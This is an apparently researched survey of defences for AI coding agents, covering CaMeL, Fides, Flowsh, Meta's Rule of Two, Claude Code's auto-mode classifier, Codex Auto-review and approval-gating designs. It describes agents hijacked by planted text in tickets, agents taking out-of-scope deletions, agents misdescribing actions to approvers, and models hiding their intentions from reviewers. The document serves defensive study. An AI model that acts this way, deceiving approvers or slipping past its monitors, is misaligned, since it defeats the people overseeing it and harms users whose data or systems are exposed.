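Progent relies on the employee's request being honest and reasonably clear, and on the approver paying attention. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand. Attacks that stay within the permitted calls are also still possible. For example, if the assistant may choose between two suppliers, hostile text can still lead it to choose the attacker's. And when a company installs Progent as a proxy outside the agent, it does not check calls to tools built into the agent.

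### Keeping the planner away from the data

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, whereas Progent lets the agent read that text and then checks its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL, building on an idea Simon Willison published in 2023. A planning model writes a program of tool calls from the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks policies before every tool call.

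Suppose the employee asks for the status of the order in the ticket. The planning model writes a program that opens the ticket, has the second model extract the order number, fetches that order and shows its status. An instruction in the ticket to fetch every customer's order doesn't change these steps. It could still cause the second model to return the wrong order number, so a policy should check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

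The planning model has to write code that handles each tool's results before seeing any of them, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the results first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found on two benchmarks that the system needed fuller descriptions of tool results to be reasonably useful. The paper describes writing them as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

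Some tasks fit this arrangement badly, however good the descriptions are. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) calls a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. An agent that never sees the data can complete only such tasks. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not one of them, because the right actions depend on what the list contains. A program can include branches that depend on the data, but only for situations the planner foresees.

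Fixing the checkout page is also data dependent. The second model could read the code and propose an edit, but that edit would count as data, and a policy would have to specify whether it may go into the shop's code.

The most recent test suggests that this costs a lot of usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a November study, first reran a selection of older attack cases with a recent model, and none succeeded even without a defence. It then generated new cases, and the differences reappeared:

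| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not compared here |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa detector | 7.5% | 40% |

PromptArmor screens tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. It let through 7.5% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for CaMeL, but completed over three times as many tasks, so a company with little at stake might reasonably prefer it. However, it offers no guarantee against an attacker who learns what its screening misses. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases. If so, the difference between the two systems is only two attacks.

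CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. (These tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, not credentials.)

### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues' own system, Fides, lets the planning model read some untrusted content but keeps track of the consequences. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, the readers of anything based on both *x* and *y* are

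R(x) ∩ R(y)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read the order, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the server log, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both. The conversation also has labels, which become stricter as the agent reads.

Before each tool call, a policy engine compares these labels with the tool's requirements. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual policies. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision to take it. The second allows data to be sent if the recipient is allowed to read it, or if the decision to send it was free of untrusted influence. This last condition lets an employee deliberately share a confidential file but prevents a ticket from causing the same disclosure.

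If these rules applied to everything the agent read, one ticket would block most of the remaining work. Fides can therefore put an untrusted result in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the planning model needs information from the contents, a separate model without tools answers in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. Fides can relax the labels on such answers because they leave little room for hidden instructions.

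However, restricting an answer to a fixed format doesn't establish that the source has the authority to give it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer has almost no room for hidden instructions, but it can determine whether confidential data leave the organisation, which still has to check that the source was entitled to approve the release.

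With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including Fides. Under the same enforced policies, Fides with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the policies off, Fides completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, because hiding and revealing data made it slightly less effective.

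The guarantee assumes that the labels are right. In May 2026, Microsoft released Fides as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. An attacker uses a report to trick the agent into opening a file of secrets. The agent may read the file, but the conversation then counts as private, so the framework blocks the agent from posting a public comment and can ask a person to decide. However, the framework treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. If the shop's programmers forgot to label the tool that reads tickets, the assistant would treat every customer's text as trusted, without warning anyone.

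Correct labels can also be too strict. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies *label creep*, in which restrictions spread through a system until it can do little useful work. In its simulations of connected agents, some features of the connections closely predicted the loss of usefulness, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96. The number of agents and the distribution of tools among them also had a substantial effect. A company could therefore reduce the problem by giving the agent that reads tickets few tools and few connections, though the evidence comes from a simulator.

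The remaining remedy is a controlled exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. *Declassification* permits a specified release of sensitive information, and *endorsement* lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. For the bug fix, a developer could read the ticket and endorse the sentence "customers pay twice when they press the button twice" as a description of the fault. The assistant could then work from that sentence alone. This takes the developer about a minute, but it means the assistant no longer handles tickets on its own.

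### Sandboxes and the shell

Rules and labels work best with tools that do one predictable thing. A coding agent does much of its work through the shell, where one command can start a script that reads hundreds of files and contacts a dozen servers. Checking the command's text against a rule does not reliably reveal what the command will do.

A sandbox instead limits what a command can do by allowing access to certain folders and network addresses and blocking the rest. It can also hide credentials by removing the environment variables in which people often store keys. If the agents in Comment and Control had run commands in an environment without secrets, the commands could not have revealed any.

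Fixed limits are hard to choose when the work varies. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a public web page, which is harmless unless the requested address contains confidential data. A sandbox that allows the site also allows the leak, while one that blocks the site prevents ordinary research.

Their system, which they developed at Microsoft, combines a sandbox with labels like those in Fides. It works as follows:

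1. The command starts in a sandbox with the labels of everything the agent has read so far.
2. Flowsh watches which files the command opens and what it receives over the network, and adds the labels of those inputs. Files the command could have read but didn't have no effect.
3. Before each outgoing request, Flowsh checks whether information with the current labels may reach that destination. If not, it holds the request back, and the agent can ask for approval to try again.
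4. Changes to files go into a separate layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies them if the policy allows. If any change breaks the policy, the user accepts or rejects them all together.
5. The new files keep their labels, so a later session cannot mistake them for trusted material.

Network requests need the earlier check because nobody can take information back from a server that has received it.

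The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the researchers assumed the attacker fully controlled the model after it had read the hostile text. Flowsh completed the most tasks among the defences that stopped every attack. The team chose the office tasks itself, so an independent test would be useful.

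All of this depends on the sandbox being secure, and sandboxes have had flaws. Rashidi's July 2026 review of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed a flaw in runc, a program many agent sandboxes rely on. The flaw let software inside a container reach the host machine's files, and runc's developers have fixed it. Anthropic has also fixed two flaws in Claude Code that took effect before a user had agreed to trust a project. One let the project run its own code, and the other could expose the user's API keys. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, participants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor under rules that required ordinary use and excluded unsafe modes.

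### What the tests leave out

Few studies compare these defences directly. Rashidi's review includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none tested its system against one from the other group on a shared benchmark. Flowsh, which appeared four months later, partly fills this gap by running sandboxes and labels on the same tasks. But nobody can yet say whether a strict tool policy would stop more attacks than a good sandbox, or how much a company gains by using both.

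Rashidi identifies four other gaps:

- *Defences rarely face known bypasses.* One study examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. None of the isolation or access-control papers tested its system against those bypasses.
- *Two groups of researchers study stale checks separately.* A file or web page can change after an agent has checked it and before the agent acts. A tool can likewise change after the agent has accepted its description.
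- *Every enforcement system assumes a correct policy.* The papers ask whether software enforces the rules, not how often people write the wrong ones.
- *Agents also do harmless-looking things that nobody requested.* In one experiment, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed a statement of what the agent was authorized to do.

The bypass figures apply to lists of *forbidden* commands. Progent blocks whatever it does not explicitly allow, so an attacker cannot bypass it just by finding a command that nobody thought to forbid. But a Progent rule that allows shell commands containing certain words could have similar weaknesses. All the defences in this section assume a correct policy, and mistakes such as a missing label in Fides or an overly broad folder list in a sandbox cause no error message. Rashidi infers gaps largely from comparisons and citations missing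 from the 39 papers, but the search was not exhaustive, so some of the missing work may exist elsewhere.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed the *Agents Rule of Two* for designers who cannot rely on detecting prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
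- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. It can also start a new session with an empty context, which removes the hostile text. Parkinson and colleagues give the same combination as an example of what their credential service should forbid.

The rule needs no labels, solver or special interpreter, and a designer can apply it on paper. But like that credential service, it prevents the system from fixing the bug unattended. The shop could split the work between two sessions, but if the session that reads the ticket also describes the fault to the other, a hostile ticket could influence the description. Either a person has to check the description, or the first session has to pass on something too simple to contain instructions, such as the name of the affected page.

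The rule is also too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Fides lets an agent read a hostile ticket and then send a confidential report to someone entitled to it. Under the Rule of Two, this session has all three properties. Yet an agent without access to private data can still publish a stranger's false claims in the shop's name. PocketOS lost its data without any attacker, because its agent could access and change a sensitive system. The rule limits the worst results of prompt injection, but companies still need least privilege to limit other harm.

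### Whether to use such agents in critical systems

AI Now draws a much stricter conclusion from Friendly Fire. It considers agents like these unfit for safety-critical and national-security work, because current models cannot separate untrusted data from instructions and no model update will change that. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. The advice extends to agents without such powers if people use their output for security-critical decisions. AI Now also considers human oversight insufficient, since people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

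Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that the weakness lies in how models handle language and that training cannot remove it. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli rejects the conclusion that this makes AI unsuitable for defensive security. Mahammadli blames a common setup that puts untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems in one process with only a classifier as protection, and says companies should separate them and enforce limits while the agent runs. Progent, CaMeL, Fides and Flowsh all assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in text it should not obey.

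Mahammadli's argument about actions is stronger than AI Now's. AI Now writes that common mitigations will fail against its attack, but its experiment ran commands directly on the user's machine without a sandbox, so it shows only that a classifier is not enough. With Flowsh, the planted program might still have run, but it could not have changed protected files or sent out confidential data without approval, as long as the sandbox and labels worked.

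Containment protects an agent's conclusions much less than its actions. When the researchers asked directly whether the library contained hidden instructions, both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 answered no, according to The Hacker News. An agent in a perfect sandbox could have given the same answer. The Progent paper, by Shi and colleagues, excludes attacks on an agent's text output from its scope. Fides would correctly mark the agent's report as untrusted, but the company would still lack a verdict it could rely on. The shop can reasonably let a contained assistant draft a fix from a stranger's ticket, because a wrong draft does little harm before someone checks it. A power grid operator who wants to know whether outside code is safe can't count on catching a wrong answer before it does harm, so AI Now's advice is sound for that use.

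## Deciding who approves a risky action

Several of the defences against hostile content, including Progent and Flowsh, end by asking for approval. When the shop's assistant wants to deploy its fix, the employee can review the request, the company can set a fixed rule in advance, or a second model can decide on the employee's behalf. The second model then holds the auditor role at the moment of action, so a wrong decision takes effect immediately.

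### Approval fatigue

A cautious coding agent asks for permission before running almost every command. Most of the commands are harmless, so approving is nearly always right, and people gradually stop reading the prompts. This is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

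The gap doesn't prove that people were careless with commands, because most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and someone may reject a plan they consider safe because they dislike the approach. But a plan is easier to judge because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it usually comes before the work starts. A permission prompt shows a line of shell code while the user is thinking about something else.

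### Fixed rules and how people loosen them

Fatigue doesn't affect fixed rules. Claude Code users can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or always ask about it. A rule that forbids an action applies even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Organisations can also use rules to restrict their staff. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators prevent Copilot's command-line tool and the code editor VS Code from skipping permission prompts.

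A rule can reflect only the circumstances its author thought of. If it allows the assistant to upload code without specifying where, it permits uploads to a public repository as well as to the shop's private one.

Users also write rules that are far too broad, often to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so permission to run Python is in practice permission to do almost anything. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

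OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed the company's coding agent, Codex, to start another copy of itself with no approvals.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

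Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a model takes over most approvals, as a research preview in March 2026. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still have to switch it on. In August, Anthropic planned to change this within a month, but in its 22 October update it still described the Enterprise change as upcoming.

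Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. It is a permission checker in several steps, and most actions never reach the model:

1. *Rules.* Claude Code first applies its fixed rules and the user's own. Reading and searching files needs no approval, because it changes nothing. Auto mode ignores allow-rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, though it leaves them in the settings file for other modes.
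2. *Routine edits.* The agent may change files inside the project folder without further checks, since the user can inspect and undo the changes later.
3. *A quick classifier.* Shell commands, web requests, new helper agents and everything else go to a separate model. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. *A careful classifier.* If the first answer is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The action runs if the second answer is favourable.
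5. *After a block.* The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without a user, it stops.

In the bug fix, the assistant could read the code and edit the checkout page without involving the classifier. Running the tests might involve it, and deploying the new version would. Anthropic lists production deployments among the actions the classifier blocks by default, along with merging a change no human has approved and approving the agent's own pull request. The classifier also takes the user's request into account, but a request to fix a bug does not include deploying the fix.

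#### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages, because those could lead it to a bad decision. For example, the agent could write that the user had already approved a deletion when they hadn't, and the classifier might then allow it. Anthropic wants the classifier to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". The classifier doesn't receive tool results either, since hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

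Anthropic also tested giving the classifier different inputs. The classifier judged overreaching actions less accurately when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The chosen arrangement has a drawback. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer, and the agent cancels job 123. The classifier can't determine who owns the job, or whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

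### Testers against the classifier

To compare human approval decisions with its classifier's, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier later judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two objected. The numbers of cases in which both or neither objected can be calculated by subtraction.

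| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier missed 11%. A tester checking the classifier's work would have added little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

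This is good evidence that people click through prompts, but weaker evidence about how a careful engineer would protect a real system. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have cared mainly about finishing the task. Also, every test command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053.

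An earlier evaluation measured both kinds of error. Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
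|---|---|---|---|
| Quick classifier alone | 850 | 3 | 18 |
| Both classifiers | 40 | 9 | 57 |

The second stage thus spares users about 810 unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The final false-block rate is 0.4%, and the miss rate on the real cases is 17%. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

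In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as approving more than they did. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

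Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. About 63 of every 1,000 flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with about 24 of every 1,000 in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

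Anthropic has a commercial interest in all these results. Auto mode lets customers leave its models running for hours, and according to the announcement, business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. The company designed the tester study and chose what to publish. But it also published the 17% figure, which is unfavorable to its product, and warned that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

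### Auto-review in Codex

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but its reviewer judges only actions outside Codex's sandbox. Codex normally works inside the sandbox, where it doesn't ask for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature replaces only the person who answers approval requests and leaves the sandbox and its limits unchanged. It is optional, and by default the requests still go to the user.

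Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, though the proportions vary with the setup. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and asked the user in the other 3. Without auto-review, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

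The reviewer also refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of invented prompt-injection attacks in three categories. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it and that it can't guarantee security. It also doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

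Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. About 42 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and about 137 against the same model with full access and no reviewer. Auto-review therefore stopped most of the attacks that would have worked. The test provides much less evidence about Anthropic's classifier because, according to Anthropic, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models with their checks switched off. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

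### When the request leaves out the limits

Independent researchers have found that automatic checkers approve most actions that exceed what the user authorized. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examined why. Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code each performed 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. For each task, an answer key defined what the agent was allowed to change. The researchers recorded each action an agent submitted to its checker and whether the checker approved it.

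| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. All three performed poorly, though, and did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. Claude Code's false-block rate was far above the 0.4% that Anthropic measured, probably because these tasks were mostly deletions, restarts and cancellations, while Anthropic's sample covered everyday work.

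Checkers approved out-of-scope actions largely because the requests left out the rules. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this, and the checker approved deleting somebody else's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. Stronger checker models did not help Codex or Qwen Code, and giving checkers more information about the files and jobs did not reduce misses overall. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

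The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to the login component. They had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
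| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ from those in the first table because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because making a checker stricter normally reduces one kind and increases the other. The agents improved too. When they repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs.

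Some errors remained even with clear rules, partly because of what the checkers couldn't read. If an agent cancels a job by number, the job owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool result, which Claude Code withholds from its classifier. In a common test procedure modelled on Qwen Code's checker, the miss rate for such cancellations was 60% without tool results and 4% with them. Withholding tool results protects the classifier from hostile text but makes it worse at recognising who owns a job. Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions even after recognising that they were poorly authorized. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 such actions that it had rated only moderately risky, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

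The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the high miss rates don't apply to ordinary work. The added sentences also came from the answer key and were always correct and complete, which real instructions often aren't. Still, the shop could easily try stating limits in its requests. If the employee asks the assistant to fix the bug "in the checkout code only, without changing payment settings or deploying", both the assistant and its checker have a rule to follow.

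### Correct refusals and broken reviews

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, designed an October study to test whether approvers honour valid permissions as well as block forbidden actions. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation in four contexts. The operation was authorized in two and forbidden in the other two. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegation is active and forbidden after the company withdraws it. Three security specialists labelled all 200 contexts. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets exactly half of them right, and so does one that judges only by the type of operation, such as by treating every refund as risky.

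Eight reviewing setups judged 160 of these cases. Two setups made no mistakes, but a model trained to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because a refund request contains nothing offensive whether or not it is authorized.

Many blocks came from failed reviews rather than refusals. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had to give its verdict and reasons in a structured format, but it often produced an answer that the software couldn't read, so the software blocked the operation. In one run, this setup prevented all 80 forbidden operations, 58 of them only because the review had failed, and completed 10 of the 80 authorized ones. After Jing and colleagues forced the model to use the correct format, the setup still prevented all the forbidden operations and completed 71 authorized ones.

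The November study found the same effect. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the new model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Adding a second reviewer has a similar drawback. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests from published access policies, for which conventional software can compute the right answer. The larger Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring a second model to agree prevented this error but also blocked 171 authorized requests that the first had approved. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for a bank transfer, but with a coding assistant it would probably send users back to their broad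 allow-rules.

### Approving the exact effect

A request that misdescribes the action can deceive even a conscientious approver. In many products, the agent writes the description that the approver reads. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if the agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval applies to exactly the action that runs.

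Their system, Agent Step-Up, resembles SUDP and works as follows:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on another machine.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description Δ, which includes every argument, and computes a digital fingerprint h = H(Δ). Any change to the call changes the fingerprint.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has built from Δ. The agent's own explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
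4. If the user agrees, the phone signs the fingerprint together with a number that is valid only once.
5. The gateway carries out the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile submitted a different call Δ′, then H(Δ′) ≠ h and nothing runs.

Tying each approval to a particular action prevented every attack in the tests that changed or reused an action after approval. Without that tie, the same attacks succeeded every time. Of the eight approval mechanisms in current agent toolkits that the researchers could test for this weakness, three tied the approval firmly to the action, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval.

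The card also changed what approvers noticed. Fifteen language models from nine vendors judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They caught an average of 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. In one case, the agent's description left out an extra recipient of an email. All 15 models approved the email based on the description but refused it when they saw the card.

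With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals happened because the experiment used placeholder text in place of real messages, and the models would not send a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

These results bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations, but they don't settle it. For a simulated approver who trusts whatever the agent writes, the card was useless when it included the explanation, and attacks succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The 15 real models made almost the same decisions with or without it. Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, but a tired employee may resemble the simulated approver more than the models, so it seems prudent to leave the explanation out or hide it until someone asks for it.

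Showing approvers the exact effect of an action does not prevent fatigue. A simulated attacker that sent many requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials against a simulated human, even with limits on the number of requests.

### How often to ask a person

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve every action may be less safe than asking them to approve only some. Turan explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), using 125 agent actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

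The study first tested whether there is a right answer to learn. Three versions of a language model, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules, sorted the actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. They agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic version labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company can't assume that its staff share one idea of what is risky.

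Turan then assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and becomes less reliable after *C* reviews. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each review beyond *C* lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. If the system asks too rarely, dangerous actions run without review. If it asks too often, they reach a reviewer who no longer pays attention. The best threshold lies in between:

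| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic's testers did get worse as the prompts accumulated, as Turan assumed, but they started at about 17%, not 100%, so the percentages in the table are no guide to real reviewers. The safest share is also high because the collection is full of difficult cases. It would presumably be much lower in everyday coding, where most actions are harmless.

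### Matching the approver to the action

A fixed rule suits actions whose acceptability doesn't depend on circumstances. The shop can always allow its assistant to read the checkout code, and always block it from sending customer records to an unknown address. Fixed rules also suit limits that no approver should be able to lift during a task. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such limits inside the company, where staff who use Auto-review must also keep Codex in a sandbox, and network rules block some destinations outright.

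A model is well suited to approving the many actions that are too varied for rules and too numerous for people to review, such as the shell commands an agent runs while looking for a bug. Using a model is clearly better than switching the checks off and, on the available evidence, better than relying on a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts. But the model needs a request that states the limits and an accurate account of the action. Even then it will miss some dangerous actions, so it should not be the only protection for a system the company can't do without.

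Human approval is well suited to a few consequential decisions, especially those that depend on what the person meant. The employee knows without being told that "the old files" meant only their own, and the November study shows that checkers do badly when nobody has written that down. People also engage more with plans than with single commands, so the start of a task is a good time to ask them. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves in those cases.

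That advice helps only if the review is careful, and even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. For the bug fix, the employee could approve the plan and its limits at the start, leave the commands in between to the classifier, and decide personally whether to release the fix. The release request should come from the deployment system, not from the assistant, and name the exact version and server. If the assistant changes the code after the employee has agreed, the release should need new approval.

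## Separating the author of a change from its reviewer

An employee who approves the release of the checkout fix still has to know whether the code is correct. Few people outside the engineering team could tell by reading it, so someone or something else has to review the change first. GitHub's rule against approving one's own change only checks that the author and reviewer use different accounts. One model can use two accounts, so the company has to decide how different the author and reviewer must be.

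### Degrees of separation

The shop has five main options for reviewing a change that its assistant has written.

| Reviewer | What the separation adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A new session of the same model | The reviewer has no earlier answer of its own to defend | It repeats mistakes the model usually makes |
| The same model under different credentials | The author cannot approve its own change, and the log shows which account did what | The reviewer's judgement is the same as before |
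| A different model from the same vendor | It catches some mistakes peculiar to one model | Related models share many mistakes |
| A model from another vendor | It is less likely to share a fault that one vendor's training has caused | Models from different vendors still share mistakes |
| A person | Someone who knows what the company wanted takes responsibility | The person may skim the code or rely on the agent's explanation |

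The reviewer needs a new session, so that it doesn't start with the author's context, and separate credentials, so that it doesn't have the author's permissions. A reviewer in a new session could still merge the change itself if it holds the author's token, and a reviewer with its own token might still be continuing the author's conversation.

### Reviewing in the author's own conversation

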